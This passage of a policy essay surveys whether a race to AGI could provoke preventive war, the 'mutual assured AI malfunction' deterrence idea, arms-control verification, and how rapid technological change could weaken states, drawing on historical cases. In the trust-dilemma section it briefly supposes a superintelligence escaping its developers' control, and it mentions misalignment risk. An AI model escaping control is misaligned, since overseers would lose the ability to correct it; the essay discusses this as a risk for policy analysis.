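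These beliefs could change. RAND ran exercises in which participants advised the American government on how to respond to the arrival of AGI. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports that participants who thought being first would give a state an advantage favoured more aggressive action, which would have required bypassing the government's normal procedures. Their advice also depended on how much time they thought was left. The exercises cannot show what a president would do, but they support the claim that beliefs about AI affect how much risk people will accept.

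Clark concludes from the RAND analysis that telling leaders how powerful AI may become could help them prepare, but might also make them more willing to attack. People who want governments to take AI seriously therefore have to consider how governments might act out of fear.

A state that believes AI will be decisive would still need to know how close a rival is to building it before deciding when to attack. Katzke and Futerman think a state could hardly hide a project to build superintelligence, because rivals can monitor its energy use, construction, supply chains and researchers. These signs could reveal that a project exists, but they are much weaker evidence of how close it is to success. Rendall and colleagues note that AI is harder to count than aircraft or missiles, and that even its developers measure its abilities imprecisely.

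The pace of AI progress creates a problem for the theory that a lead would provoke an attack. If progress is gradual, rivals can see the danger coming, but they can also catch up. If it is sudden enough to be decisive, they may get very little warning. A government would probably have to attack based on a forecast, as the United States did in Iraq, and could easily attack a project that was years from success or would never succeed.

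An intelligence explosion that outsiders could see happening would be more dangerous. Rendall and colleagues think leaders might then risk nuclear war, as President Kennedy did over the Soviet missiles in Cuba. In the table's terms, leaders' estimate of the danger might jump from 2 to 50 per cent within weeks, leaving little time to negotiate.

### Whether an attack would work

An attacker could aim at data centres, chip factories, power supplies, the models themselves or the people who build them. But a country with a large AI industry has many such targets. A RAND researcher argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of them on the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. Copies of a model can also survive the destruction of the data centre where it was trained.

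The attacker might not need to destroy so much. Katzke and Futerman point out that it would only have to remove the rival's lead, which a limited attack might achieve if the most advanced work took place in a few buildings. A government that moved its project to one heavily guarded site to keep out spies would make such an attack easier. In a passage that Clark quotes, Burdette and Demelash instead recommend several dispersed and strengthened data centres, so that progress does not depend on a few vulnerable sites.

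In March 2026, during the war with Iran, Iranian drones damaged Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. The attacks show that a state can use fairly cheap weapons to damage valuable computing sites within range. Reaching sites spread across the United States or China would be much harder. The war had started for other reasons, so the attacks are not evidence that a lead in AI provokes a war.

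More effective attacks also tend to carry a greater risk of retaliation. Mueller explains that an attack subtle enough to conceal may do only limited damage, whereas everyone would know who had launched a large missile strike. A cyberattack that delayed a training run by a month would carry little risk of nuclear war, but would rarely save a state from permanent inferiority. Destroying a superpower's AI industry might save it, but with a much greater risk of catastrophic retaliation. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either country starting a war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looks harmless.

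Katzke and Futerman are less reassured. They think a state might expect both sides to stop a limited attack from escalating to nuclear war, since neither would want one. They also cite a war game about an AI race in which the states that fell behind regularly ended up in direct military conflict. Such games can reveal motives that planners have overlooked, but the players lose nothing if they misjudge retaliation, and the organisers choose how powerful the AI will be.

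AI could also make an existing dispute more dangerous. Much of the world's supply of advanced chips comes from Taiwan, which China claims, and Rendall and colleagues argue that an AI race would raise the chance of a crisis there turning into war. A government already close to fighting over the island might see damaging its rival's AI programme as another reason to go to war. This is more plausible than a surprise attack with no prior dispute, because AI would not be the only reason to risk war.

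### An attack by the state in front

Burdette and Demelash find it relatively more likely that a state would attack to *preserve* a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. The attacker would then be the state winning the race, rather than the one losing it, as assumed so far.

A state with a monopoly on AGI fits theories of preventive war, which usually have a declining state as the attacker, because its advantage is at its height and it can expect to lose some of it once others catch up. It also has fewer doubts to overcome than a state that is behind, because it knows that AGI is possible and what it can do, while the other state has to rely on forecasts. If AGI has strengthened its military, it may also expect its attack to work and the retaliation to be weaker, which is how Bostrom's safe first strike could come about.

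The closest precedent is the American nuclear monopoly, when moral objections and doubts about victory kept the United States from attacking. Both could apply again. By Fearon's argument, AGI does not make it safe to attack a lagging country that can still deliver nuclear weapons. A country with a monopoly on AGI would be more tempted to sabotage its rivals' laboratories or cut off their chips than to attack their nuclear forces.

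### Mutual assured AI malfunction

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose in *Superintelligence Strategy* that governments could keep the peace by threatening to sabotage any state's aggressive bid for sole dominance through AI. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang ran the data company Scale AI when they wrote it. They call the idea *mutual assured AI malfunction*, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Rivals might begin with covert cyberattacks and go as far as bombing data centres. Since each state expects this, none should make the bid.

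The two kinds of deterrence work differently:

| | Nuclear deterrence | AI malfunction |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers a response | A nuclear attack | A bid for dominance |
| How a state knows | Missile warnings and explosions | Intelligence about a rival's research |
| When it responds | After the attack | Before the project succeeds |
| What it must be able to do | Keep some weapons safe | Disable enough of the rival's project |

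A nuclear power can wait for unmistakable evidence of an attack because its submarines can retaliate afterwards. Under MAIM, a state that waits for proof may be too late to stop a rival. It therefore has to decide in advance which activity counts as a bid for dominance, detect that activity in a rival, and have a working means of sabotage.

Critics doubt all three. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* argues that intelligence about a rival's progress would rarely be reliable enough to justify starting a war, partly because there is no obvious threshold for attacking. A threshold based on the size of a training run would soon be outdated, because better algorithms would make a run of the same size more powerful. A state might also gamble on reaching superintelligence before anyone stopped it.

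Mueller notes that drawing an explicit red line makes a threat more believable, but the opponent also learns how far it can safely go. Threatening to retaliate in kind may not protect the leading state either, because a state that is losing the race might willingly sacrifice its own AI programme to destroy a better one.

MAIM also conflicts with the advice to protect data centres. If the threat of sabotage keeps the peace, each side's AI projects have to stay vulnerable. A government that buried its computers and spread them around the country would make them harder to attack, but its rivals might conclude that it was preparing a bid for dominance. They would then have a reason to attack before the work was finished, as Israel did with the Osirak reactor. Leaving the data centres exposed would reassure those rivals, but the centres would also be vulnerable to criminals, terrorists and other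 enemies.

In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) advise the United States to protect itself whichever country reaches AGI first, rather than try to win the race or slow it down. It would make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled weapons. The belief that coming second means defeat is one of the main reasons to attack, and these measures would weaken it. A hidden submarine force similarly allows a state to wait instead of striking early. But the strategy would be expensive, and a rival could still misread it as preparation for a fight.

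MAIM describes one real reason for caution, since a state that openly tried to dominate the others could expect sabotage. It is much less convincing as a stable system, because without agreed limits and good information, a nervous state could sabotage a harmless project.

### Whether a faster race would be safer

Sarah Kreps, a political scientist at Cornell University, argues in her essay for the collection that the most dangerous time is the period before AGI, when states cannot judge one another's abilities, intentions or limits. She expects AGI in 15 to 30 years and, unlike most people who worry about speed, thinks that getting through this period sooner could make miscalculation less likely.

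She also expects AGI to help. It could predict how a blockade might affect an opponent's politics, for example, or warn leaders that a move they considered defensive would look like preparation for war. If rivals used similar systems, their forecasts might converge even if their aims still differed.

Her argument depends on openness as well as speed, because she assumes that governments and leading companies can observe test results, the scale of training runs and other signs of progress. She accepts that a state that reveals its progress may lose ground to one that keeps its own secret. She also recognises that AI systems make errors, which could contribute to escalation if leaders trusted the systems too much.

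Shortening the dangerous period reduces the total risk of war only if racing does not make each year much more dangerous. If the risk is 1 per cent a year for 15 years, the total is about 14 per cent. Cutting the period to five years reduces it to about 5 per cent, but if the race triples the annual risk, the total returns to about 14 per cent. Brundage gives reasons to expect such a rise. Competition already tempts companies to cut corners on safety and security, and he argues that the pace and complexity of change will make international crises likely. He also expected computers to outperform people at almost all economically valuable computer work by the end of 2027, which would leave little time to agree on the openness that Kreps wants.

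Her historical example also partly weakens her argument. She cites the US-Soviet crises of 1945 to 1962 as evidence that uncertainty is dangerous, but the atomic bomb already existed by then. The danger declined only as both sides built forces that could survive an attack and learned how to deal with each other. The arrival of AGI might likewise begin an ambiguous period instead of ending one.

Uncertainty can also make governments too confident. Rendall and colleagues warn that one side might enter a confrontation without knowing that the other had already broken into its computers. Fearon is more hopeful about the same possibility, arguing that if neither side can be sure its own systems will work, both should be less willing to start a complicated military operation. This holds only if both sides have similar doubts. A state that was confident of its own systems and had secretly penetrated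 its rival's would be more tempted to attack.

Speed by itself therefore does little to support Kreps's case. Reliable information about rivals would help, and a slower race would leave more time to arrange it.

### Whether a leader could credibly promise restraint

The state that is ahead could try to remove its rivals' reason to attack by promising not to abuse its lead. Such a promise faces an extreme form of the commitment problem, because a state with a decisive advantage could break it without fear of punishment.

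Some American supporters of a race make the promise harder to believe. Dario Amodei has written that democracies should use AI to achieve "robust military superiority", perhaps leading to an "eternal 1991", a reference to the year when the Soviet collapse left the United States without an equal. Katzke and Futerman think such statements give China and Russia good reason to worry. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, proposed that the United States build a lead and then use part of it to work on safety while negotiating from strength. Rendall and colleagues object that this assumes both that China would not launch a preventive war first and that the United States would make safety a priority once it was ahead.

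A leading state would have to reassure its rivals mainly through actions. Mueller observes that reputations change slowly, and that foreign governments believe a state's actions over its words when the two conflict. His list of possible measures includes joint development by American and Chinese companies, inspections, and even deliberately leaving some AI infrastructure open to attack. Leaving infrastructure exposed would give a rival a way to punish the leading state for breaking its word. But a state racing hard to win would struggle to look harmless whatever else it did.

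Promising not to *build* superintelligence is more credible than promising not to exploit it, because rivals can check the promise while they can still respond. Katzke and Futerman argue that both states would want to keep such an agreement if each trusted the other. They model the choice as a trust dilemma. Each state scores 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it scores 2 and the other scores 0. With these scores, a state should hold back if it thinks its rival has more than a one in nine chance of doing the same.

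The result depends heavily on the reward for racing alone. If that reward were 9 instead of 2, a state would need to think its rival more likely than not to hold back before holding back itself. If it were 11, racing would always be the better choice, and the game would become a prisoner's dilemma, in which both race even though both would prefer mutual restraint. Katzke and Futerman set the reward low because they think even the winner might lose control of its AI or have its political system overthrown by whoever controlled the AI. Leaders who feared only their rivals would set it much higher. Root's game-theory model for RAND, in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (2026), also extends to the shared risks of misuse, misalignment and proliferation, which could create the conditions for cooperation.

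Another example from Katzke and Futerman shows how much trust an agreement would need. Suppose American leaders think there is a 10 per cent chance that their own superintelligence would escape control, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build one if they do not. If they consider the two outcomes equally bad, they will build their own. An agreement would have to bring their estimate of the chance of Chinese cheating below 10 per cent to change that decision.

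Experts disagree about whether inspections could do this. Katzke and Futerman are optimistic because they expect a superintelligence project to be easy to distinguish from civilian AI and separate from the rest of the economy. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, political scientists who study arms control, reach nearly the opposite conclusion in the RAND and Perry World House collection. Civilian and military AI are often the same technology, so inspectors would have to look into a country's military and commercial secrets. Vaynman and Volpe suggest that leading states and companies form a cartel to make military AI recognisable, for instance through distinct hardware or watermarks that others can verify.

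The two positions are partly about different things. Inspectors may be able to spot a giant training project even if they cannot tell what an ordinary AI model is for. But this would help only while superintelligence required such a project. Rendall and colleagues expect that better algorithms will eventually make superintelligence possible on widely available hardware, which would make cheating much harder to detect. They suggest that AGI might help states monitor agreements or bind themselves to them, but those tools might arrive only after the most dangerous part of the race. In the meantime, they think joint research on AI safety could succeed even if arms control fails, because each country would benefit if the other knew how to control its AI.

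## How fast change could break a state

Rapid technological change could weaken a government enough that it loses control of its country, even without a war against another state. It could give people abilities that only officials used to have, or create more work than officials can do.

### What a state has to keep doing

A state survives by controlling violence, raising revenue, deciding disputes and keeping enough public acceptance that most people obey the law without being forced. New weapons could let a gang match the police before the police adapt. Income could move into forms that existing taxes do not cover. If AI can draft a lawsuit for a few dollars, people may file more cases than judges can hear. Public acceptance could also fall. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) warns that if AGI took many people's jobs, it could leave them insecure and without a sense of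 purpose, while change could outpace institutions and erode trust in democracy.

These functions support one another. A state that cannot collect taxes cannot pay its police, and unpaid police may start taking bribes. Failure can also come suddenly, because enforcement works only while most people obey. Suppose that 10,000 people can each gain $10 by cheating on a tax, that the fine is $100, and that the tax office can catch 100 cheats a year. Some people cheat whatever the odds. If there are 500 of them, the office catches one in five, so the average cheat pays $20 in fines and nobody else is tempted. If there are 1,200, it catches one in 12, and the average falls to about $8, less than the $10 gain, so others join in until all 10,000 are cheating. To deter them, the office would have to catch more than 1,000 people a year, over ten times its capacity.

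Speed matters because the office needs time to grow. If new software raises the number of determined cheats from 500 to 1,200 over ten years, an office that grows by 10 per cent a year will stay ahead of them. If the same rise takes one year, the office can catch only 110 of them, and obedience collapses.

### Hammond's argument

In the first of his essays for the Foundation for American Innovation, Samuel Hammond imagines that everyone can suddenly buy cheap glasses that see through walls and clothing. People could accept the loss of privacy, line their buildings and underwear with lead, or create an authority that can inspect everyone's glasses. Voluntary restraint would not last, because each person gains by using the glasses whatever other people do. Hammond thinks AI will have similar effects. It can already identify people by their walk and work out what someone is typing from the sound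 of the keys.

Hammond's second essay explains why this might weaken governments, using the economist Ronald Coase's idea of *transaction costs*, the costs of finding partners, striking bargains and checking that people keep to them. Governments do some jobs because these costs are too high for people to arrange them privately. If AI lowers the costs enough, private bodies can take the jobs over. Liberal governments also face legal limits on using the new tools. The American constitution protects suspects from having to incriminate themselves, for example, so the police could not freely use a near-perfect lie detector, but most private organisations could. Hammond also expects businesses to adopt AI much faster than governments do. A liberal state could therefore lose power relative to the rest of society even while its abilities improved.

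The third essay turns this into a dated scenario for the United States:

- In the early 2030s, regulators cannot keep track of a booming economy. AI-written lawsuits swamp the courts, so businesses turn to private arbitration by AI judges. Tax revenue falls as income shifts from wages to capital and AI accountants make everyone's affairs more complicated.
- In the later 2030s, families leave public schools, neighbourhoods run their own surveillance, and the federal government hands more and more of its work to contractors.
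- After 2040, the world consists of police states and Gulf-style monarchies, failed states, and open societies whose governments have rebuilt themselves around AI. The United States would count as a failed state except for a scattering of self-governing enclaves.

In a later interview with Forethought, a research organisation, Hammond compares the overload of courts and regulators to a "distributed denial of service" attack, in which hackers disable a website by flooding it with requests.

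Hammond offers the scenario as informed speculation, and it assumes that the US government changes little or not at all. The scenario depends heavily on that assumption, because a court that receives ten times as many filings could use AI to sort them, raise its fees or penalise frivolous claims. Courts have so far met the problem on a small scale. By late 2025 a database kept by the researcher Damien Charlotin listed more than 500 cases worldwide in which someone had submitted material that AI had invented, while American state courts alone receive tens of millions of cases a year.

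The fall in tax revenue also depends on governments leaving their tax laws unchanged. If wages make up 60 per cent of national income, a government that taxes wages at 30 per cent and income from capital at 15 per cent collects 24 per cent of national income. If the share of wages falls to 30 per cent, it collects 19.5 per cent. Economic growth of 23 per cent would make up the loss without any change in the law, which would take little more than four years at the 5 per cent annual growth in Hammond's scenario. The danger is greater if wages collapse before the growth arrives, or if owners of capital can move their income abroad.

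Hammond's main example of private bodies displacing a government is ride-hailing. In New York, ride-hailing companies cut taxis' share of trips from about 90 per cent to 10 per cent in five years, which he describes as a miniature regime change. But the city still regulates the industry. Its taxi commission now licenses the drivers and vehicles that work for Uber and Lyft, and in 2018 the city capped the number of vehicles and approved minimum pay for the drivers.

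In his scenario, the gap between open and proprietary models widens by about 2030, but open-weight models in 2026 are only months behind proprietary ones. Powerful AI may therefore reach the public sooner than he assumed.

*Ninety-five theses on AI* also treats state collapse and regime change as one prediction, although a regime can fall without the state collapsing. In the Arab uprisings of 2011, which Hammond attributes partly to the internet, protesters brought down the rulers of Tunisia and Egypt, but courts, armies and tax offices there kept working. Libya and Yemen broke apart. People in all four countries had access to similar technology, so the outcome must have depended heavily on existing institutions.

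### The narrow corridor

Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argue in *The Narrow Corridor* (2019) that liberty needs a strong state and a strong society, each able to restrain the other. If society is too weak, the state becomes a "despotic Leviathan" that represses its people. If the state is too weak, it becomes an "absent Leviathan" that cannot protect them. Free countries occupy the corridor between the two. Bullock and colleagues, who apply this idea to AGI, explain that the corridor is narrow because officials and private groups both keep trying to gain power, and because new technology can upset the balance between them. A country cannot simply copy another's institutions, since the right balance depends on its own history and economy.

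AGI could push a country out of the corridor on either side. A government can regulate only what it can observe, and AI could help it follow payments, movements and conversations in far more detail. But citizens could use AI to create fake identities or financial structures too complex for officials to untangle. Bullock and colleagues call this a "legibility arms race". Electronic payments have already helped India to suppress its black market, while cryptocurrencies have given criminals new ways to launder money.

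A state could also damage itself by enforcing the law too strictly. In 2022 the American road-safety regulator had Tesla recall software that let cars roll slowly through empty junctions instead of stopping, behaviour the software had learned from human drivers. Police officers usually ignore this offence. A government that used AI to punish every such offence would gain control but might lose public support.

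Mass unemployment could also give the state more power over its citizens. Bullock and colleagues cite research suggesting that factory employment made democracy more likely, because industrial workers could organise easily and were hard to suppress. If AI did most of the work, a general strike would do a ruler much less harm.

*Mapping the Narrow Corridor with Large Language Models* (2026), which uses language models to score the power of state and society in different countries over time, gives the corridor theory only weak support. Britain and the United States end up inside the corridor, while Iran leaves it after 1979 and China after 1949, as Acemoglu and Robinson's book would predict. The Democratic Republic of the Congo scores about 3.2 for both state and society, compared with 5.7 and 6.4 for Colombia. But the models may have learned these judgements from the book or from discussions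 of it. The paper also dates a peak in state power under Mobutu to before the Congo's independence in 1960, although he did not take full power until 1965.

Because the framework allows for both outcomes, it cannot show that fast change is more likely to end in collapse than in tyranny.

### Cheap and costly weapons

In *You and the Atomic Bomb*, an essay of October 1945, George Orwell argued that power tends to concentrate when the dominant weapon is expensive or hard to make, and that ordinary people have a chance when it is cheap and simple. He put tanks, battleships and bombers in the first group, and rifles, muskets, longbows and hand grenades in the second. He expected the atomic bomb to leave two or three enormous states that could neither conquer one another nor be overthrown by their own people. If the bomb had been as cheap as a bicycle, he thought, it might have brought back barbarism,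 but it might also have ended the centralised police state.

History loosely fits the rule that expensive weapons strengthen rulers and cheap ones strengthen their opponents. Siege cannon cost more than most nobles could afford, and kings used them to break open the nobles' castles. Cheap rifles helped guerrillas drive out colonial rulers. The longbow, also cheap, fits less well, because English kings ordered their subjects to practise with it and used the archers in their own wars.

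Orwell's rule leaves out the need for organisation. Fighters need food, pay, training and commanders, and a government can usually supply these to more people than a rebel can. Most governments have therefore survived the spread of the AK-47. AI could matter more than a new rifle because it might do some of the planning and coordination that small groups find hard. Orwell also noted that a simple weapon helps the weak only while nobody can counter it.

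AI belongs in both groups by Orwell's test, because training a leading model is extremely expensive but copying one costs almost nothing. AI will favour governments and large companies if a conflict depends on having the best model or on running millions of copies at once, but it will favour their challengers if a model several months old is good enough to do serious damage.

### Olson and Huntington on rapid change

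The claim that the speed of change itself destabilises states is much older than the debate about AI. After the Second World War, American officials generally assumed that economic growth would make poor countries peaceful. An essay from the Carnegie Endowment (2011) calls the theory behind this assumption the "sunny view that all good things went together".

In *Rapid Growth as a Destabilizing Force*, the economist Mancur Olson (1963) argued that fast economic growth destabilises states because it breaks up the families, castes and guilds that keep people loyal to the existing order. Growth also creates newly rich people who lack political influence and newly poor people who resent their fall, and it draws people into cities, where agitators can reach them more easily.

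Olson added that growth can make most people poorer. Suppose four people earn $10 a day and a fifth earns $60. If the four fall to $9 while the fifth rises to $84, average income grows by 20 per cent, but most people lose a tenth of their income. Rising prices can have the same effect when wages lag behind. So can heavy investment, because people have to consume less in the meantime. Poor countries also had few institutions to help those who lost out.

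His examples included Russia before 1917 and Cuba before Castro, which had both grown quickly, and the rising Communist vote in Czechoslovakia during the 1950s. The American Interest's *Rapid Growth as a Destabilizing Force* (2006), an essay that borrows his title, calls the Czechoslovak example silly because the government controlled the elections, but considers his general argument at least half right. It gives more weight to rules than to the pace of growth. It cites West Germany and Japan, which grew very fast after 1945 and became more stable, under rules that the occupying powers had largely imposed.

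Olson thought rapid decline, like rapid growth, could be destabilising. He accepted that even if unrest had accompanied every period of fast growth, this would not prove his hypothesis, since something else might have caused both.

The political scientist Samuel Huntington (1968) offered a broader theory in *Political Order in Changing Societies*. He argued that modern societies tend to be stable, but that the process of modernising destabilises them. As people move to cities, learn to read and follow the news, they expect more from politics and start to take part. If parties, courts and civil services develop more slowly, the new participants have no peaceful way to get what they want, and riots, coups and insurgencies follow.

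Much of his evidence came from the 1950s and 1960s. American defence officials counted 34 military conflicts in 1958 and 57 in 1965. The countries with the lowest and highest literacy were more stable than those in between:

| Share of people who could read | Countries | Unstable countries |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10% | 6 | 3 |
| 10–25% | 12 | 10 |
| 25–60% | 23 | 22 |
| 60–90% | 15 | 12 |
| Above 90% | 23 | 5 |

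Huntington also cited a correlation of 0.647, across 67 countries, between political instability and the rate of change in such things as schooling, literacy and urban population. Taken alone, the rate of change would account for about 42 per cent of the differences in instability between countries. He believed that later modernisers had a harder time because they had to do everything at once. By one estimate, modernising leaders took 183 years to consolidate their position in England and 89 in the United States, but an average of only 29 in 21 countries that began in the early twentieth century.

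The correlation is weaker evidence than it looks. It does not control for income, colonial rule or ethnic conflict, and Huntington noted that the last two seemed to predict insurgency better than poverty did. It also compares change between 1935 and 1962 with instability between 1955 and 1961, so some of the unrest came before some of the change. His theory is also hard to test because he held that every poor country was already modernising by the 1960s, which left no truly traditional societies for comparison.

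The evidence since Huntington's book is mixed. In a foreword to the book, Francis Fukuyama cites the Iranian revolution as a clear case of modernisation that outran political institutions. But he notes that the world was much calmer between 1968 and 2006 than between 1945 and 1968. Poor countries kept modernising after 1968. One possible explanation for the calm is that their institutions caught up, and another is that the end of the colonial empires had caused much of the earlier violence.

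### What statistical models of state failure find

The US government began funding a larger study in 1994, through what became the Political Instability Task Force. Its researchers compared countries that suffered civil war, mass killing or a violent or undemocratic change of regime with similar countries that did not. In a 2010 paper, Jack Goldstone and colleagues reported that a simple model could tell the two groups apart two years in advance with over 80 per cent accuracy, using data from 1955 to 2003. It had four predictors:

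- the type of regime
- infant mortality, which stands in for poverty and poor public services
- armed conflict in several neighbouring countries
- official discrimination against a minority

Regime type mattered most. Partial democracies with bitter factional divisions were in the greatest danger, while full democracies and full autocracies were much safer.

An accuracy of 80 per cent is less useful for forecasting than it sounds. Suppose three of 160 countries are about to become unstable, and the model classifies 80 per cent of each group correctly. It will flag two or three of the countries in danger but also about 31 of the 157 safe ones, so only about one warning in 14 will be right.

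None of the four predictors measures how fast a country is changing, but other researchers have tested economic growth more directly. Using data from 1950 to 1990, Adam Przeworski and colleagues found that democracies were more likely to survive when their economies were growing and more likely to fall after incomes had dropped. In a 2004 study of African countries, Edward Miguel and colleagues estimated that a five-percentage-point drop in economic growth raised the risk of civil conflict the following year by about half, although other economists dispute the result.

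There is little evidence that fast growth predicts state failure once researchers allow for income and regime type, and sudden decline seems more dangerous. China's economy, for example, grew by roughly 10 per cent a year for three decades, and its state became stronger. The country's most serious unrest, in 1989, followed a burst of inflation, which fits Olson's point about prices better than his point about growth.

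These findings count against the general claim that rapid change breaks states, but no large country in the data went through change as fast as the AI scenarios, which pack a century of technological progress into a decade. The American Interest raises a related objection to averages with the example of the Comet, the first passenger jet, which flew safely on most of its flights until a few ended in disaster. AI could also raise national income while millions of office workers lose their pay. Average growth would then hide the kind of decline that has been dangerous before.

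### Whether AI helps governments or their challengers

Earlier technology that made people easier to monitor tended to enlarge governments. Hammond himself cites research by Nicola Mastrorocco and Edoardo Teso on the United States between 1817 and 1905, which found that the federal bureaucracy grew as railways and telegraph lines reached new areas and let politicians supervise distant officials more closely. More recently, China's leaders responded to the Arab uprisings by investing more in internet surveillance, and prevented a similar revolt.

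Some governments are now adopting AI quickly. In July 2025 the US Government Accountability Office reported that 11 federal agencies had nearly doubled their uses of AI, from 571 in 2023 to 1,110 in 2024. Their uses of generative AI, which produces text and images, rose from 32 to 282. These counts do not measure how much each use achieves, and Bullock and colleagues note that most federal uses in an earlier inventory involved gathering data or supporting decisions rather than systems that acted independently.

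The benefits are also uncertain. In a British trial with 20,000 civil servants, participants estimated that an AI assistant saved them 26 minutes a day. A separate evaluation at the Department for Business and Trade, also published in 2025, found no evidence that such savings had made staff more productive. Better detection does not necessarily give a state more control either. Bullock and colleagues describe a tax department that used AI to find fraudulent firms. Inspectors confirmed that the firms it identified did not exist, but officials were slow and inconsistent in acting on the results because they had no clear procedure.

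Governments can also weaken themselves for reasons unrelated to technology. The US Internal Revenue Service lost about a quarter of its staff in the first half of 2025, mainly because the administration wanted a smaller workforce. An agency that had lost so many staff would struggle with a flood of AI-written tax returns, but the technology would be only part of the cause.

Rose Hadshar, a researcher at Forethought, worries more about power becoming too concentrated. In an interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi, she argues that checks and balances evolved for people working at human speed, and that a small elite with vast numbers of AI workers might bypass them. Elections could continue but no longer matter. This would be a failure of democracy rather than of the state, since the government, or whoever controlled it, would still hold power.

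The researchers interviewed in Forethought's *Liberalism Forever* are more hopeful. They argue that most of the standard arguments for free markets and democracy still hold in a world of explosive growth, and that several become stronger. But institutions can be worth having and still fail during a transition, so this is a more complete reply to people who want to replace liberal institutions than to Hammond, who wants to save them.

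### Where states are losing ground

The International Committee of the Red Cross estimated in 2025 that about 200 million people lived in areas that armed groups controlled or contested. Several governments suffered serious losses that year:

- In the Democratic Republic of the Congo, M23 rebels captured Goma and Bukavu, the two largest cities in the east.
- In Sudan, the paramilitary Rapid Support Forces took El Fasher, the army's last major stronghold in Darfur.
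- In Mali, jihadists blockaded fuel supplies to the capital.
- In Haiti, gangs controlled most of Port-au-Prince.

Some of these groups use cheap drones, but AI does not explain their success. Their opponents were poor and divided governments, which fits the statistical models. Foreign support also helped in Sudan and in the Congo, where United Nations experts have reported that Rwandan troops fought alongside M23. These cases show how quickly a weak state can lose territory, but they are not evidence that rapid technological change weakens strong states.

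No rich democracy has suffered state failure since 1945, but wealth does not guarantee the survival of other kinds of state. Huntington ranked the Soviet Union with Britain and the United States among the world's most effectively governed countries, yet it broke up in 1991. Fukuyama argues that this happened because too few people, even among its leaders, still believed in its right to rule. A state that has lost its legitimacy may look strong to outsiders until people stop obeying it.

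In *The Sovereign Individual* (1997), James Dale Davidson and William Rees-Mogg predicted that encrypted digital money would put wealth beyond the reach of tax collectors and so undermine the nation state. Rich countries now collect about 34 per cent of their national income in tax on average, slightly more than in 1997. The internet changed how people work and shop, but most still had employers, who reported their wages and withheld their taxes.

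*The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) argues that AI's effects could differ from those of earlier automation because AI can do mental work, spread worldwide and serve almost any purpose. The US federal government gets about half its revenue from personal income tax and about a third from payroll taxes. If AI replaced many workers quickly, it would shrink the base of both taxes just as millions of people needed help, and the government would have to find new sources of revenue before the old ones ran out.

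## Past upheavals blamed on new technology

Modern statistics don't cover any change as fast as the one AI might bring, so people who fear such a change often argue from older history. Their most common example is printing, but writers have also blamed upheavals on javelins, cannon, muskets and Facebook.

| Upheaval | Technology and date | Proposed mechanism | Toll | Time to a new order | Rival explanation |
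|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of the Bronze Age, about 1220–1170 BC | Javelins and long swords, in use before 1200 BC | Cheap infantry could beat royal chariots | Unknown; the Greek palace states and the Hittite Empire disappeared | About 300 years or more | Drought, costly wars, broken trade |
| Fall of small lordships, from about 1450 | Cannon, 1320s | Only rich rulers could afford to break castle walls | No separate estimate | Up to 400 years | Taxation, marriage, inheritance |
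| Conquest of the Americas, from 1492 | Ocean-going ships and guns, 15th century | Invaders had weapons that their victims lacked | Perhaps 50 million by 1600 | 14 years in central Mexico, under Spanish rule | Disease, local rivalries |
| Reformation wars, 1524–1648 | Printing, 1450s | Cheap books spread dissent | 5 to 8 million in the Thirty Years' War alone | 124 years | Dynastic rivalry, older grievances |
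| English Civil War, 1642–51 | Printing, 1450s | Dissenters could find one another | About 190,000 in England, and a larger share of the population in Ireland | 18 years to the king's return, 47 to the settlement of 1689 | Taxes, religion, rebellions in Scotland and Ireland |
| Musket Wars, 1818–40 | Muskets, first used in battle about 1807 | Tribes with guns attacked tribes without them | About 20,000 | About 20 years | Custom, new crops |
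| Arab uprisings, from 2010 | Social media, mid-2000s | Protesters could organise quickly | A few hundred in Tunisia, over 500,000 in Syria | Under a year for elections in Tunisia; none by 2025 in Libya or Yemen | Unemployment, food prices, corrupt rulers |

### Printing and the wars of religion

Johannes Gutenberg printed his first books in Mainz in the 1450s. After Martin Luther began his protest against the Catholic Church in 1517, printers spread his pamphlets faster than the Church could suppress them. Brookings' *Gutenberg's message to the AI era* argues that printing's secondary effects, including the Reformation, mattered more than the press itself.

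There is good evidence that printing helped Protestantism spread. The economist Jared Rubin estimated in 2014 that cities with a press by 1500 were at least 29 percentage points more likely to be Protestant by 1600. Richer cities might have attracted both printers and Protestants, so he used each city's distance from Mainz to separate the effect of the press.

The link from Protestantism to war is weaker. In Bohemia, followers of the preacher Jan Hus fought the Church and the emperor from 1419 to 1434, before Gutenberg had printed anything. Venice was Europe's leading centre of printing in 1500 and stayed Catholic. In the Thirty Years' War, Catholic France fought on the Protestant side because its kings feared the Habsburgs, the Catholic rulers of Spain and Austria. Printing probably widened the religious division and made it harder to reverse, but rulers had their own reasons to fight.

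Samuel Hammond applies the argument to England in the first of his Foundation for American Innovation essays. He accepts that the English Civil War had many immediate causes and that the printing press was two centuries old when the war began. But he says the war came as printed output took off, between the King James Bible of 1611 and the first regular English newspaper about 55 years later. He argues that religious dissenters could now find one another and that Parliament's controls over the press "all but collapsed in 1643".

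His dates are a problem because the war began in August 1642. Historians usually date the collapse of press controls to 1641, when Parliament abolished the court that punished illegal printers, and say Parliament tried to restore licensing in 1643. By 1641 the king and Parliament were already quarrelling over taxes, religion and a rebellion in Scotland. Printers' output rose from fewer than 1,000 titles in 1640 to about 4,000 in 1642, so the political breakdown probably did at least as much to free the press as the press did to cause it. The flood of pamphlets may then have made compromise harder.

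First Things' *The King and the Swarm* traces an even longer chain, from print to the Reformation, European exploration, modern science and finally the execution of Charles I. A cause with so many effects cannot explain why England went to war in 1642 rather than 40 years earlier or later.

### Cannon and the small lordships

European armies had cannon by the 1320s, but the guns could not reliably break castle walls until about 1450. Once they could, castles no longer protected nobles from their kings. Over about a year in 1449–50, the French king used the improved guns to retake dozens of English-held strongholds in Normandy.

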